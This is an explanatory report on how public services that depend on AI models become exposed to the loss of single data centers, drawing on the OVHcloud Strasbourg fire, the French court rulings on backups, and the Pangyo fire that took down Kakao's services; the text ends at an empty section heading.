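# Physical single points of failure when public services depend on AI

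## How a public service comes to depend on a single data center

A single point of failure is a part whose loss alone stops a whole service. Public services that run on computers have many small ones and usually one big one, the data center, which houses the servers and the power and cooling equipment they need. Since 2025 several governments have added AI models to the services they offer citizens and to the software their staff use. The models run in a small number of data centers, and a fire, a flood, a cooling failure or a drone can disable any of those centers. Whether the service then stops depends on its owners' earlier decisions about copies of the data, standby sites and the work that staff can still do by hand.

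### One claim and everything under it

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a tenant loses her job and applies for housing support. She photographs a payslip and a rental contract and sends both through a government app. An AI model reads them, extracts the income and rent, and puts the claim in one of three queues: complete, incomplete or urgent. A caseworker starts with the urgent claims.

Her phone first has to reach the agency over a network, and an identity service has to confirm who she is. The agency's program then takes in her files, looks up her earlier claims in a database, and passes the documents to the model. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Running it to get an answer, called inference, requires accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs built for the calculations that AI models need. Accelerators use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of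 it into heat, so they need cooling as well as power.

The data center building supplies the servers with power and cooling. Electricity normally comes from the grid. If the grid fails, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which is a bank of batteries with its electronics, powers the equipment until the generators start. Chillers, pumps and fans remove heat. If they stop, the operator has to switch the servers off or risk losing them, even if the power is still on. The tenant sees none of this, and the caseworker may not know which city the building is in.

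GOV.UK Chat is an assistant that answers questions using pages from GOV.UK, the British government's website. Users first sign in with GOV.UK One Login, the government's identity service, according to the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*. The engineers' manual, *Support GOV.UK Chat*, describes how the phone app sends a question through a proxy (a relay server) to a program on GOV.UK's own hosting, which calls language models through Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents out AI models. Before a model writes an answer, the program searches official pages for relevant passages, a method that *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) calls retrieval-augmented generation. To answer a question, the service therefore needs the sign-in, proxy, hosting, search and Bedrock to work at the same time, and at least two organizations run them.

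### The vocabulary of copies and standbys

Cloud providers such as Amazon group their data centers into regions, which are clusters of data centers in one area. An availability zone is one or more data centers within a region, with its own power and cooling, so a power cut in one zone should leave the others running.

A backup is a stored copy of data from an earlier moment, and a replica is a copy that software keeps up to date continuously. Neither restores a service by itself, because somebody still needs working servers to load the data onto. 국가인공지능전략위원회, the committee that sets Korea's national AI strategy, does not count backups as a disaster recovery system in its plan for rebuilding government computing, *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026). It wants agencies that have such a system to keep separate backups as well.

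Failover is the switch from a failed site to a standby site. The Korean plan distinguishes two common arrangements. In an active-active setup, two or more centers run at once and share the traffic, so if one fails, the rest keep handling requests. In an active-standby setup, the second center stands by until operators switch to it, and it sometimes has less equipment than the main one. The control plane, meaning the systems that start, stop, configure and redirect other systems, carries out the switch. If a fire destroys the building that houses the control plane, operators may be unable to switch to the standby even if it is in working order.

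Two targets define how much downtime and data loss an agency will accept. The recovery time objective is the longest a service may be down after a disaster. Korean financial rules, which the committee cites for comparison, set it at 3 hours for the core work of financial companies and 24 hours for that of insurers. The recovery point objective is the longest period of recent data the agency may lose. An agency that backs up its claims database every night and keeps no replica can lose almost a day of claims, so it could not reliably meet a recovery point objective of one hour.

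### Parts in series and sites in parallel

Availability is the share of time during which a part works. A part that is available 99.9% of the time is down for just under nine hours a year, which most agencies could live with. But the tenant's claim needs every part in the chain, and when parts stand in series like this their availabilities multiply. With five parts:

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.995

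The service is available 99.5% of the time, which leaves about 44 hours of downtime a year. No single part was down for more than nine hours.

If two sites run in parallel and either can do the whole job, the service fails only when both are down at once. Their unavailabilities therefore multiply: 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025, or about 13 minutes of downtime a year.

| Arrangement | Availability | Down per year |
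|---|---|---|
| One part | 99.9% | 8.8 hours |
| Five such parts in series (one site) | 99.5% | 44 hours |
| Two such sites, both needed | 99.0% | 87 hours |
| Two such sites, either one enough | 99.9975% | 13 minutes |
| The same two sites with one shared sign-in service at 99.9% | 99.9% | 9 hours |

The 13-minute figure holds only if failover is instant, each site has enough accelerators for everyone, and the two sites fail independently. The last assumption is the weakest because a common-cause failure (one event or fault that disables several supposedly independent parts at once) makes the multiplication invalid. The bottom row of the table shows a milder version of this problem, in which a single sign-in service in front of both sites raises the downtime from 13 minutes to nine hours.

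The average also doesn't show how long each outage lasts. Forty-four hours a year could mean short faults every year or a single three-month outage every fifty years. Large fires cause long outages. After the September 2025 fire at Korea's government data center in Daejeon, the last of 709 systems came back on day 95. For the tenant in the example, who has rent to pay, how long the longest outage lasts matters far more than the yearly average.

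### Assistants, and services that stop without the AI

How much a data center outage disrupts a public service depends on how the service uses AI. AI is in the critical path if the service stops or degrades badly without it. Otherwise it is an assistant, and staff or citizens can ignore it for a week with some inconvenience. The same model can be either. A model that sorts claims is an assistant if caseworkers can open the payslips themselves and take claims in order of arrival, but it is in the critical path if the agency receives ten thousand claims a day and no longer employs the people who used to read them.

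Most of the AI systems governments have launched so far are assistants. Korea is the clearest case of AI across a whole government. MLex's *South Korea initiative to let public-sector workers use outside AI tools* (2025) reports that two ministries announced a common AI platform in November 2025, which lets central and local officials use private companies' models inside the government's own networks. The platform offers about 30 generative models, ten shared search databases and common interfaces, according to *공공 AX 기반 행정 혁신 전략*, a brief for a local public corporation by 신 (2026). The brief places the platform at the Daegu center of the National Information Resources Service, the agency that runs the government's data centers. On July 14, 2026, the government opened an AI legal assistant on this platform to every civil servant in the country. Its answers are material for review and never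 the final legal judgment, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's note, *공무원이 직접 만든 ‘AI 법령 비서’ 시범 개시* (2026). If the assistant stopped working, officials would go back to looking up statutes themselves.

A second Korean system, OnAI, covers more of officials' daily work, combining AI search and drafting with mail, messaging, video meetings and approvals. Its official collaboration tools went live on April 30, 2026. The ministry in charge planned to bring it to more than 40 central agencies in the second half of the year, according to Samsung SDS (2026), which supplies one of the tools. Officials can do without AI meeting summaries more easily than without the approval software, but where the two share a platform, they may well fail together.

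Britain added GOV.UK Chat to the government's phone app in May 2026. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app then had 563,000 registered users, who can opt in to the assistant. It runs on Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock. The official record, *GOV.UK Chat*, by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes a tool that gives guidance and takes no decisions or actions for the user. The ordinary search and menus remain available. The system "coped comfortably with demand" in the pilots, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026), but that doesn't show how it would cope with the loss of a data center.

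The American counterpart, America.gov, opened in late September 2026 with Google as technology partner. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions but cannot yet file an application (The News International, *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services*, 2026). If it goes down, citizens can still use the agencies' own sites. That may not stay a comfortable alternative, because the administration wants America.gov to be the main portal for federal services (Washenko, *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*, 2026).

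Some public services already depend more heavily on AI. Naver, Korea's largest search company, runs an AI service that regularly calls people who live alone, most of them old, to assess their health and mood. In May 2026 it reached about 50,000 people through more than 160 institutions, according to Digital Today. If the calls stop, nothing visibly breaks, but someone who has fallen ill may go unnoticed for longer unless the institution has enough staff to make the calls. OECD's *Leveraging AI for government transformation* describes models in Korea's flood warning network that predict river levels from more than 670 observation stations and send alerts to drivers' navigation apps. The network grew from 75 monitoring points to 223. Forecasters could presumably cover some of these by hand, but probably not all of them, and not during a storm.

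There are plans to move other services in the same direction. In June 2026, Korea was already piloting a conversational service that books public facilities and issues electronic certificates. *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too* (Kim and Han, 2026) reports that a larger public project, "AI for All", is expected to handle tasks ranging from certificates to welfare applications. Its first release, due in December 2026, is mainly a chatbot, and agents that carry out tasks are due to follow in 2027. Park Yun-kyu, the official responsible, wants agencies and firms to reorganize work around AI instead of adding AI tools to existing work, according to an interview report, *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "모두의 AI, 산업 플랫폼으로"⋯KTX 예매 등 AI 에이전트 연계* (최, 2026).

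A service can also come to depend on an assistant without any such plan. Trendall wrote that the British government hopes GOV.UK Chat will relieve the burden on existing service channels. If it does, the obvious next step is to put fewer people on the telephones. The chatbot and the record describing it as guidance would not have changed, but an outage would now send users to a phone line that no longer had enough staff to answer them. An agency therefore has to ask again every year or so who would do the work the next day if the AI went off overnight, and how much of it they could do.

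### Why the hosting ends up in few places

Public services come to depend on a single data center through a series of reasonable decisions, and the first is to save money by sharing infrastructure. Korea's common platform exists so that agencies do not all pay for the same thing, and 신 advises small public corporations, which cannot afford their own GPUs or models, to use it rather than build their own. The OECD gives similar reasons for Korea's shared government data centers, saying that a smaller technology footprint costs less and that a shared building makes it easier to meet the government's requirements for security and backup. Sharing does save money, but it also makes separate services depend on the same infrastructure. The public-facing AI version of Government24, Korea's main portal for official services, uses the common platform's search and model interfaces. Digital Today reported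 that this version links the services of 325 organizations and that its official launch is planned for the last quarter of 2026. Unless the platform can also run at a second site, an outage in Daegu would disable the portal's AI and the civil servants' legal assistant at the same time.

Accelerators push services toward a single data center more strongly than ordinary servers do, because they are expensive, need heavy power and cooling, and are worth their price only when busy. Korea's interior ministry considered adding GPUs in Daegu but decided against it for these reasons, including the prospect of idle capacity in quiet periods, according to ETNews' *정부, 민간 AIDC서 GPU서비스 직접 조달…공공 클라우드 개방 가속* (2026). But a standby site is idle capacity kept for recovery. Korea's plan for sharing out 16,832 government GPUs in 2027, mostly for model development and research, also discourages idle capacity.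 An organization that uses 20% or less of its allocation for two months running must explain how it will increase its use, and may eventually lose the GPUs. This rule is sensible for research, but applied to a public service, it would remove the spare capacity that the service needs after a failure.

The government also depends on a single supply chain for GPUs. It regards this as a long-term problem, and in September 2026 it put out a tender for more than 25 servers with Korean-made chips, as 한 (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] 공무원 AI도 국산 NPU로…범정부 인프라 다변화 속도*, reported. The servers alone cost about 10 billion won. A second make of chip protects against a shortage or a price rise, but it protects against a fire only if the new servers are in a different building.

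Security rules narrow the choice further. Korean public bodies keep their internal networks strictly separate from the internet, as Asia Business Daily's *Selected as the Official Collaboration Tool for "OnAI"* explains. Ministries on the national administrative network therefore had little access to private clouds until the Daegu center opened a partnership zone, where private cloud companies run systems for the government, according to Bizhankook's *Enemy of Public AI* (2026). Samsung SDS's cloud in that zone received the National Intelligence Service's highest security grade in 2025. Such clearance draws agencies with sensitive work to the same building. 최 (2026), in *민관 협력으로 공공 클라우드 품질 높인다…대구센터 14개 시스템 통합 MSP 추진*, reported that the zone had housed 51 systems of 22 agencies by May 2026, and that 16 systems had moved there because of the Daejeon fire. Recovering from the fire thus concentrated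 more systems in Daegu.

Rules about where data may be kept also limit the choice of data center. The Korean committee wants classified data to stay in government and public data centers, while sensitive and open data may go to private clouds. In Britain, Defra's *Amazon Bedrock*, the environment department's guidance for its staff, points to Amazon's London region as the way to meet the country's data-residency needs. A rule that keeps data in the country excludes every foreign site as a standby, so a provider with only one region there has no second region to use. Habit and procurement also contribute to the dependence. In an answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), a minister said the British government reached Anthropic's models through an existing agreement with Amazon Web Services. Using an existing contract is faster than writing a new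 one, and it puts the new service with the same provider as the old ones.

A second data center doesn't provide a backup if a service needs both buildings to run. To ease a shortage of GPUs in Daegu, the Korean government will rent GPUs in Samsung SDS's data center in Dongtan, in a physically isolated area with a dedicated line to the government network, once the intelligence service has finished its security check. ETNews describes this as the first time the government has bought GPU service directly from a private AI data center. The rental adds capacity, but a service whose program and data stay in Daegu while its model runs in Dongtan fails if either building or the line between them fails. If each building is available 99.5% of the time, that service is down for about 87 hours a year, not counting failures of the line. Downtime would fall to minutes a year only if each building held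 the program, the data and enough accelerators to run the service alone.

The government is dispersing its ordinary systems, but AI accelerators are being concentrated. The government plans to close the Daejeon center by 2030 and move the 693 systems there to other public data centers and private clouds, according to a report on the 2027 budget by 한 (2026), in *내년 범정부 IT 인프라 대전환…클라우드·이중화에 예산 집중*. In August 2026, work began in Haenam, on the southwest coast, on a National AI Computing Center with 15,000 AI chips at one site, according to 한 (2026), in *[현장] "AI 공급망 핵심 국가로"…정부·민간 협력 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공*.

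## What counts as a separate copy: the OVHcloud fire in Strasbourg

An agency that runs a service at one site can still keep a separate copy of its data. But suppliers use that term for a copy on another disk in the same server as well as for one in another city. To know what it has bought, the agency has to specify which event the copy must survive. On March 10, 2021, a fire broke out at the Strasbourg site of OVHcloud, a French company that was then Europe's largest cloud provider. At least one customer learned only weeks later that its backups had been in the same building as its server.

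### Another disk, another building, another region

Disks fail often, so hosting companies commonly keep data on more than one. Keeping a copy further away protects against larger and rarer events, but usually costs more.

| Where the second copy is | What it survives | What can still destroy both copies |
|---|---|---|
| Another disk in the same room | A failed disk | A fire in the room |
| Another room in the same building | A fire that the walls and floors hold back | A fire that spreads through the building |
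| Another building on the same site | The loss of one building | A fire that jumps across, or a flood over the whole site |
| Another site in the same area | The loss of a whole site | An earthquake, a wide flood or a military attack |
| Another region | A disaster across the whole area | A deletion or software fault that reaches both copies |

Korea's government lost files in the Daejeon fire of 2025 because no copy existed outside the center, and some of Amazon's customers in the Gulf also lost their data in the drone strikes of 2026. Distance does not protect against mistaken deletion, the last row of the table. A replica in another region repeats the deletion within seconds, while a backup from last night, even one in the next room, still holds the file. An agency therefore needs both a distant copy and an older one, and a single distant backup can be both.

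Adding copies inside one building soon stops helping. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one disk in a hundred fails in a given year and that a building burns down once in ten thousand years. An agency keeps the original and three copies on four disks in one building. The chance that all four disks fail in the same year is 0.01⁴, or one in a hundred million, so practically all the remaining risk is fire, at one in ten thousand. Now the agency moves one of the copies to another city. To lose everything in a fire, it must lose the first building and the distant copy in the same year:

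0.0001 × (0.01 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.000001

That is about one in a million. The agency has cut its risk by a factor of a hundred without buying another disk. Adding a fifth disk in the first building would have left the risk almost unchanged.

### The night of the fire

OVHcloud had been building its Strasbourg site in stages since 2012. In March 2021, four buildings, SBG1 to SBG4, were in use and a fifth was under construction. SBG2 had six levels, a steel frame, and wooden floors with a coating meant to hold back a fire for one hour. Openings in the facade let in outside air to cool the servers and save electricity.

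BEA-RI, France's bureau for investigating industrial accidents, reconstructed the night of the fire in its *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022). At 12:35 a.m. an alarm went off, and cameras recorded fires starting almost simultaneously in two ground-floor power rooms of SBG2, one at a UPS and the other at the lead-acid batteries connected to it. Two minutes later a guard found thick black smoke. Staff left the building and called the fire service at 12:42, and the first firefighters arrived at 12:59.

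The investigators did not establish the exact cause. Technicians had worked on the UPS in the preceding days because it kept switching, for no known reason, to a mode that bypasses its electronics. Sensors behind the UPS units recorded unusual humidity at about 11:15 p.m. and a further rise shortly after 12:30 a.m. Moisture can cause a short circuit, and there was cooling equipment nearby, but the readings may have been a measurement error. BEA-RI listed moisture, the recent maintenance and operation outside the normal range as possible explanations. It had no access to the findings of experts appointed by a Strasbourg court, and OVHcloud said it had no record of the UPS's voltage, current or operating mode at the time of the failure.

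How the fire spread is much clearer. Within 15 minutes, smoke had set off detectors on every floor, because the building was designed to let air through for cooling and this let smoke through too. OVHcloud had not installed automatic extinguishing systems in any of the five buildings. No regulation specifically required them for server rooms, which French law doesn't class as hazardous installations. Sprinklers or water mist could have acted on the fire before the firefighters arrived, without exposing anyone to live electrical equipment. The fire had spread through the whole first floor by about 1:40 and the whole building by about 2:00.

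The firefighters saw electric arcs in the power room and could not use large amounts of water until the current was off, which took an hour and a half. The site had no master switch that anyone could reach safely during a fire, so the grid operator had to cut the supply remotely from an upstream substation at 1:50. The site's backup power also hindered the effort to save the building. OVHcloud's staff first had to disable the generators, which would have started automatically when the grid supply stopped, and the batteries kept supplying current for about twenty minutes after the cut. The only hydrant delivered less than the 60 cubic meters an hour that the rules required. A pump boat arrived at about 3:00, and the fire was out at 10:02.

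The fire destroyed SBG2 and four of the twelve rooms in SBG1, a stack of shipping containers next to it. SBG3, on the other side of SBG2, fared better behind a two-hour fire wall and a block of stairs, even though people had left some fire doors open during the evacuation. OVHcloud later wrote off all of SBG1 after smoke appeared during an attempt to restart it, according to TechRadar's *OVH has had to can a second data centre following fire*.

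Customers in SBG3 and SBG4 also lost service, although the fire had not reached their servers. OVHcloud had cut power to the whole site, and its founder, Octave Klaba, announced that nothing would restart that day because staff could not get in (Claims Journal, 2021). To bring the servers back, staff had to isolate the electrical systems, inspect and clean the buildings and restart them in stages, according to BTW Media's *The OVHcloud fire showed that data locality is not disaster separation*. A customer with one server in SBG2 and a copy in SBG3 would have kept the data but could not have used it during the shutdown. A power failure had already hit SBG1 and SBG4 together in November 2017 (Carnino and Marquet, 2019).

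### Who lost service and who lost data

About 3.6 million websites were unreachable at the worst point, according to public figures that BEA-RI cites. Most of these sites did not necessarily lose anything for good, so the count is a poor measure of permanent data loss, which depended on where each customer had a copy.

OVHcloud told its clients to activate their disaster recovery plans. Claims Journal named the French government and the Centre Pompidou, the national modern art museum in Paris, among those clients. When a member of parliament raised the fire in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, the junior minister Olivia Grégoire answered that every state IT department systematically backs up its data in duplicate. If the departments always did so, and kept the duplicates away from Strasbourg, the state lost time but no data. However, Grégoire was describing a general practice and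 did not list what burned.

Some of the private customers who lost data had bought a server without a backup. Others had paid OVHcloud for backups, which it kept in the building that burned. The law firm Ziegler & Associés brought a group claim, at first for 70 customers seeking €1.9 million, according to Computer Weekly's *OVHCloud hit with customer class action over March 2021 datacentre fire*. Datacenter Dynamics reported that the claim had grown to more than 140 customers and over €10 million by the time the investigators published their findings. Two companies sued on their own in the commercial court in Lille, which ruled on what counts as a separate copy.

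### "Physically isolated" in court

France Bati Courtage runs a network of home renovation brokers and finds nearly all its business through its websites. It rented a virtual server from OVHcloud and added an option for automatic daily backups. OVHcloud advertised that it exported each backup and then replicated it three times, and it promised in the contract to keep the backup storage "physically isolated" from the infrastructure on which the server ran. After the fire, Bati Courtage repeatedly asked for its data. On April 3, more than three weeks after the fire, OVHcloud told the company that the backups had been destroyed too. According to the Tribunal de commerce de Lille Métropole's *Jugement du 26 janvier 2023* (2023), they had been in the same building as the server.

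OVHcloud argued that it had sold a local backup, that the contract did not oblige it to use another data center, and that the customer had not bought remote storage. The argument has some basis. A second machine in the same building is physically isolated from the first in the sense that one can break without the other, and many people in the trade would call that a backup. But the court found that OVHcloud had not used the words "local backup" anywhere in its offer. OVHcloud had not shown that it sold a remote option at the time or that it had warned the customer, and the web pages it submitted dated from September 2022, eighteen months after the fire. OVHcloud's own evidence included a 2017 document on backup policy that recommended three copies, at least one of them at an external site.

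Bati Courtage had no chance to negotiate the terms, and French law interprets such a contract against the party that wrote it. The court therefore read "physically isolated" to mean stored in a different physical place from the main server's data. OVHcloud had broken the contract by keeping all three replicas with the original.

This was enough to decide the case, but it doesn't settle how far apart the copies must be. SBG1 was a physically different place from SBG2, yet a third of SBG1's rooms burned. The judges observed that OVHcloud had 32 data centers on 13 sites and could have used another site. But they did not read the clause as requiring a different site, so a provider could arguably satisfy it by keeping the copy in the building next door.

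The court also struck out two other terms. One listed fire as a force majeure event that released OVHcloud from its duties. Since a customer needs a backup only after a disaster, the judges held that this term removed the main obligation from the backup contract. The other capped OVHcloud's liability at the fees for the previous six months, which came to €1,800.48. The court found this cap significantly unbalanced. It awarded Bati Courtage €94,102 in damages plus €7,000 in legal costs, though the company had asked for almost €6.5 million.

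The company lost on fire safety. The judges called the choice of shipping containers without automatic extinguishing surprising and unusual, but they found no breach of law and no proof that the choice had contributed to the destruction. BEA-RI was more critical, counting the lack of automatic extinguishing among the factors that had helped the fire spread. It also found that the site fell short of the rules on water for firefighting, though its investigators doubted that the required water alone would have saved SBG2.

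The court accepted that Bati Courtage's sites had been down for a month. The company got back online using old copies that it had kept itself. These were out of date and nobody had designed them as a disaster plan, but they were more useful than three fresh replicas in the burned building because they were stored somewhere other than Strasbourg.

Bluepad, which sells project management software, had taken more care over location. It believed its main server was in SBG1 and the backup server it paid for was in SBG2, but both were in SBG2, according to Datacenter Dynamics' *A poor argument in court won't help your recovery from disaster*. OVHcloud's management console had displayed the wrong building, and the company told the court that this location was only an internal reference. In March 2023 the judges held that the location was part of the contract and OVHcloud could not change it without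 the customer's agreement. OVHcloud had recovered the backup server with its data intact, but accidentally wiped the disk before returning it.

Bluepad's case is more troubling for a public agency than Bati Courtage's. Bati Courtage could have asked what "isolated" meant, but Bluepad had specified two buildings, could see both on its screen, and had no practical way to discover that the screen was wrong. The two buildings also stood side by side, so even if OVHcloud had put the servers where it said, whether Bluepad's main server survived would have depended on which room of SBG1 it was in.

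Both judgments come from a court of first instance. The Barreau de Paris (2023), the city's bar association, presented them that month as examples of the rule against unbalanced terms in standard contracts. OVHcloud said it would appeal, according to Blocks and Files, so the judgments are more safely treated as one court's reading of the clause than as settled French law.

### Delhi, five years later

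In early June 2026, the Indian telecom company Tata Communications told its shareholders about a fire at STT Delhi 2, a small 1.1-megawatt data center in New Delhi. Nobody was hurt. The preliminary explanation is that lithium batteries caught fire, according to ServerNews' *Пожар из-за литиевых АКБ в индийском ЦОД STT GDC нанёс масштабный ущерб* (2026). After the Strasbourg fire, BEA-RI had noted that data centers were increasingly using lithium batteries instead of lead ones. A lithium cell can go into thermal runaway, in which it heats itself and the heating spreads to the cells around it. The investigators advised using large amounts of water in that case to extinguish and cool the batteries.

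The same fire had very different consequences for two of the customers. Google lost the use of network equipment there that linked local users to its cloud. On June 23 it was still dealing with delays and lost data packets, but it had other capacity in the area and was adding more. Matrix Cellular, which sells SIM cards for international travel, was struggling to restore twenty years of data. The Irish Times' *Even the cloud cannot solve everything* (2026) describes a company that feared losing more than two decades of operational and business records. A complete, usable copy in any other building would have reduced this to an interruption. Presumably Matrix had no copy elsewhere, or had one that was incomplete or that it could not restore. The rulings in Lille were three years old by then, and the advice to keep a copy in another building is much older.

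### What a buyer would have to write down

"Separate", "isolated" and "redundant" are too vague for a contract, because a provider can meet all of them with a second machine in the same room. A usable clause first states what the customer can recover after a specific loss, for example: "If fire destroys the building that holds the original, the customer can still restore all data up to the previous night." It then gives the address of each copy and lists what the two locations share, such as power, cooling and administrator accounts. If the copy has to survive the loss of a whole site, the clause must explicitly require another site, because even the judges' reading of "physically isolated" does not require one.

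Bluepad's experience adds two terms. The provider may not move a copy without written consent, and the customer may check the location without relying on the provider's console, for example through an on-site audit. The most convincing check is to restore the data from the second copy while the first is out of reach, which also reveals incomplete backups. Bati Courtage's three-week wait suggests a deadline for the provider to report which copies have survived, so that a customer who has lost the backup can start rebuilding sooner.

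A public standard could spare each agency from negotiating all this alone. OVHcloud already held a security approval from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, which allowed it to host data for public bodies and operators of essential services. BEA-RI concluded that this approval should also take account of the industry's fire-safety recommendations, because the fire had exposed a physical weakness in a provider that such bodies relied on. It also recommended fire-resistant walls and floors between server rooms, especially where one room backs up another. These would better protect a copy kept in a second room, though not as well as keeping it in a separate building.

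OVHcloud adopted a "hyper-resilience" plan after the fire. The company says the safety levels in its data centers exceed legal requirements and insurers' recommendations (OVHcloud, 2025). The plan should make a fire less likely to destroy a building, but customers still have to find out which building their second copy is in.

OVHcloud objected in court that customers got what they paid for. It described Bati Courtage's package as inexpensive, and a cap of €1,800.48 for six months' fees implies a price of about €300 a month. The websites on that server brought in a gross margin of about €38,500 a month, so Bati Courtage could easily have afforded another copy with another host. The objection succeeds against a customer who bought no backup at all. In June 2022 the same court had found OVHcloud not liable to Adomos, which had rented two servers and declined the backup option.

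Bati Courtage, however, had bought the backup option, which OVHcloud had advertised as a way to put data in a safe place. The Tribunal de commerce de Lille Métropole refused to take the low price into account, because the law excludes price from the test for unbalanced terms. Selling a cheap copy in the same building is reasonable if the seller says where it is, and many customers with unimportant data would be right to buy it. A public agency could buy it for data such as a lunch menu. If the agency also uses it for housing claims, it saves on the monthly fee, but tenants have to find their payslips and prove their income again if a fire destroys both copies.

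## Whether a standby can take over: Kakao and Naver in the Pangyo fire

A copy in another city would have saved Bati Courtage's data, but its websites would have stayed down until somebody loaded that copy onto working servers. A service that cannot be down that long needs a standby site with servers and data already in place, and a way to switch to it. Kakao, which runs Korea's most popular messaging app, had standby servers in a second data center when a fire cut off its main one in Pangyo, south of Seoul, on October 15, 2022. Kakao still took more than five days to restore all its services. Naver had servers in the same building and restored most of its main services within 12 hours.

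### From a copy to a running service

Suppose the housing agency's data center loses power on a Saturday afternoon. A second site has an up-to-date replica of the claims database, idle servers and enough accelerators for the AI model. Before a tenant can file a claim again, the agency has to detect the loss, decide to switch, redirect traffic, start the programs at the second site, restore logins and check the data. Each step can depend on something in the data center that lost power.

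Detecting a failure requires monitoring that runs somewhere else and a clear sign that something has failed. In December 2022, a network switch at the Japanese carrier NTT Docomo lost its link to the rest of the network but kept its links to the servers up. The servers would switch to the standby only if their own link dropped, so they did not switch. About 2.42 million customers had trouble getting online for almost five hours, according to *令和４年度電気通信事故に関する検証報告*, a review of that year's telecom accidents by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

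The decision to switch is hard because the replica may lack the last few seconds of claims, and switching back later is also risky. The person on duty may therefore prefer to wait for the power to return. Somebody needs the authority to order the switch and a rule for when to do so. When a customer database at Rakuten Mobile, another Japanese carrier, became overloaded in September 2022, the company had an emergency mode that bypasses the database. But staff had to rely on their own judgment about when to use it, and they were running it by hand for the first time. Rakuten has since specified which alarms call for the emergency mode and automated it to run within ten minutes.

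Staff redirect traffic by changing the network settings that tell phones and browsers where to find the service. To start the standby, they need the program, its settings, its passwords and enough free servers. The program is often stored as container images, which are packages that hold a program and most of what it needs to run. The tools for both steps belong to the control plane, so the agency needs a second copy of them outside the first building.

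Tenants need the identity service to reach their claims. Engineers also need their own accounts to reach the servers, so staff logins often have to work before anything else.

Before people start using the standby, the agency also has to check that the standby's data are complete and undamaged. During an outage in July 2022, engineers at KDDI, a third Japanese carrier, reset overloaded call-handling exchanges. The exchanges restarted in a faulty state after loading backup files that the overload had corrupted. This was one reason the outage lasted more than 61 hours.

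The steps stand in series, so their chances of success multiply just as availabilities do. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six has a nine-in-ten chance of working:

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

Failover would then fail almost half the time. If failover always worked at once, a service with two sites that are each available 99.5% of the time would be down for 13 minutes a year. If failover works 53% of the time, and the agency otherwise has to wait for the first site to return, downtime rises to about 21 hours a year. Raising the success rate of each step to 99% cuts that to less than three hours. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes the steps fail independently, and at Kakao a single power cut disabled the tools for several of them.

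### A battery fire under the power cables

SK C&C, an IT company in the SK conglomerate, opened the Pangyo data center in 2016. At about 3:30 p.m. on October 15, 2022, a fire started on the third basement level, in a room that held lithium-ion batteries for the UPS. The journalists Choi and Cha reported that SK C&C's monitoring system had shown normal temperatures until just before the fire. The gas extinguishers went off, but gas works poorly on lithium-ion battery fires. Cha reported in *Lee Jong-ho* that the fire service was still investigating the exact cause when the science minister took questions on December 6.

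The battery fire caused a power failure because of the building's layout. Kang reports in *SK C&C Data Center Was Vulnerable to Fire from the Design Stage* that the main cable to Kakao's servers ran along the ceiling directly above the batteries. The generators, the UPS and the main power supply were on the same floor. The fire damaged the cable and some of the UPS units, and thousands of Kakao's servers lost power. An industry source told Kang that designers usually put this equipment on different floors, and suspected that an old land-use dispute explained the layout. The provincial government had allowed computer rooms only on the second and third floors, so SK C&C could not use the fourth to sixth as planned.

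To fight the fire with water, the authorities shut off power to the whole building, including servers that the fire had not reached. Firefighters in Strasbourg had needed a similar shutdown nineteen months earlier, so a tenant could have expected one, but Kakao did not. The company received no notice of the power cut, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which reviewed the case because the outage affected up to 580,000 users in Japan. Kakao had planned to switch to another data center if equipment in Pangyo failed, but the power went off before staff could do it. That kind of plan works for maintenance or a slow cooling failure, but in a fire the main site may not stay up long enough to hand over the service.

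The fire was out at 11:45 p.m. Power returned in stages and was fully back at about 5 a.m. on October 19. Kakao restored the last of its services at about 11 p.m. on October 20, after 127 hours and 33 minutes.

### Why a messaging company counted as infrastructure

KakaoTalk had more than 43 million users in a country of 51 million, according to *Kakao unveils measures to prevent recurrence of service disruptions* (Seon, 2022). Koreans also used Kakao's apps to call taxis, get directions and pay for things, and most of these apps required a KakaoTalk login. Data Center Dynamics' *South Korea's government to grill Kakao after data center fire* quotes a description of the messenger as "practically national communications infrastructure."

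The fire also disrupted services that had no servers in Pangyo. Data Center Dynamics reported in December that many other companies used KakaoTalk to verify customers' identities. Kakao Bank ran in a data center owned by LG and escaped the power cut, but Hwang's *Why Is Only Kakao Causing Issues When Naver Also Shares Data Centers?* listed it among the services that were difficult to use because they relied on KakaoTalk accounts. If a public agency's only login is run by a private company, people can't log in to the agency's services when that company's login fails.

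The government treated the outage as a national emergency. President Yoon Suk-yeol called the next day for both companies' services to be restored quickly, according to Reuters' *S.Korea's Yoon calls for quick resumption of popular messaging, portal services* (2022), and the science minister took charge of a disaster headquarters. On October 19, when some services were still down, Lee, Lee and Kang's *Boss of Korea's biggest social media service resigns after massive outage* (2022) reported that Namkoong Whon, one of Kakao's two chief executives, had resigned over the outage. But Korea's disaster-management duties for telecom companies did not cover Kakao, Naver or data center operators at the time. Parliament voted to close this gap in December, according to Shin & Kim's *부가통신서비스의 안정성 확보 의무를 강화하는 내용으로 정보통신 관련 3법이 개정되었습니다* (2022).

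Regulators told Kakao to open a channel for damage reports, and people filed 105,116. Of these, 14,918 concerned paid services, and 13,198 mentioned financial losses from the failure of free ones. The remaining 77,000 presumably came from users of free services who reported no financial loss. The total leaves out anyone who did not file a report, so it is a rough measure of the harm. Heo and Joo (2026), in *A Study on Measures to Strengthen the Continuity of Information and Data*, put the reported compensation at 27.5 billion won.

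### What Kakao could not do without Pangyo

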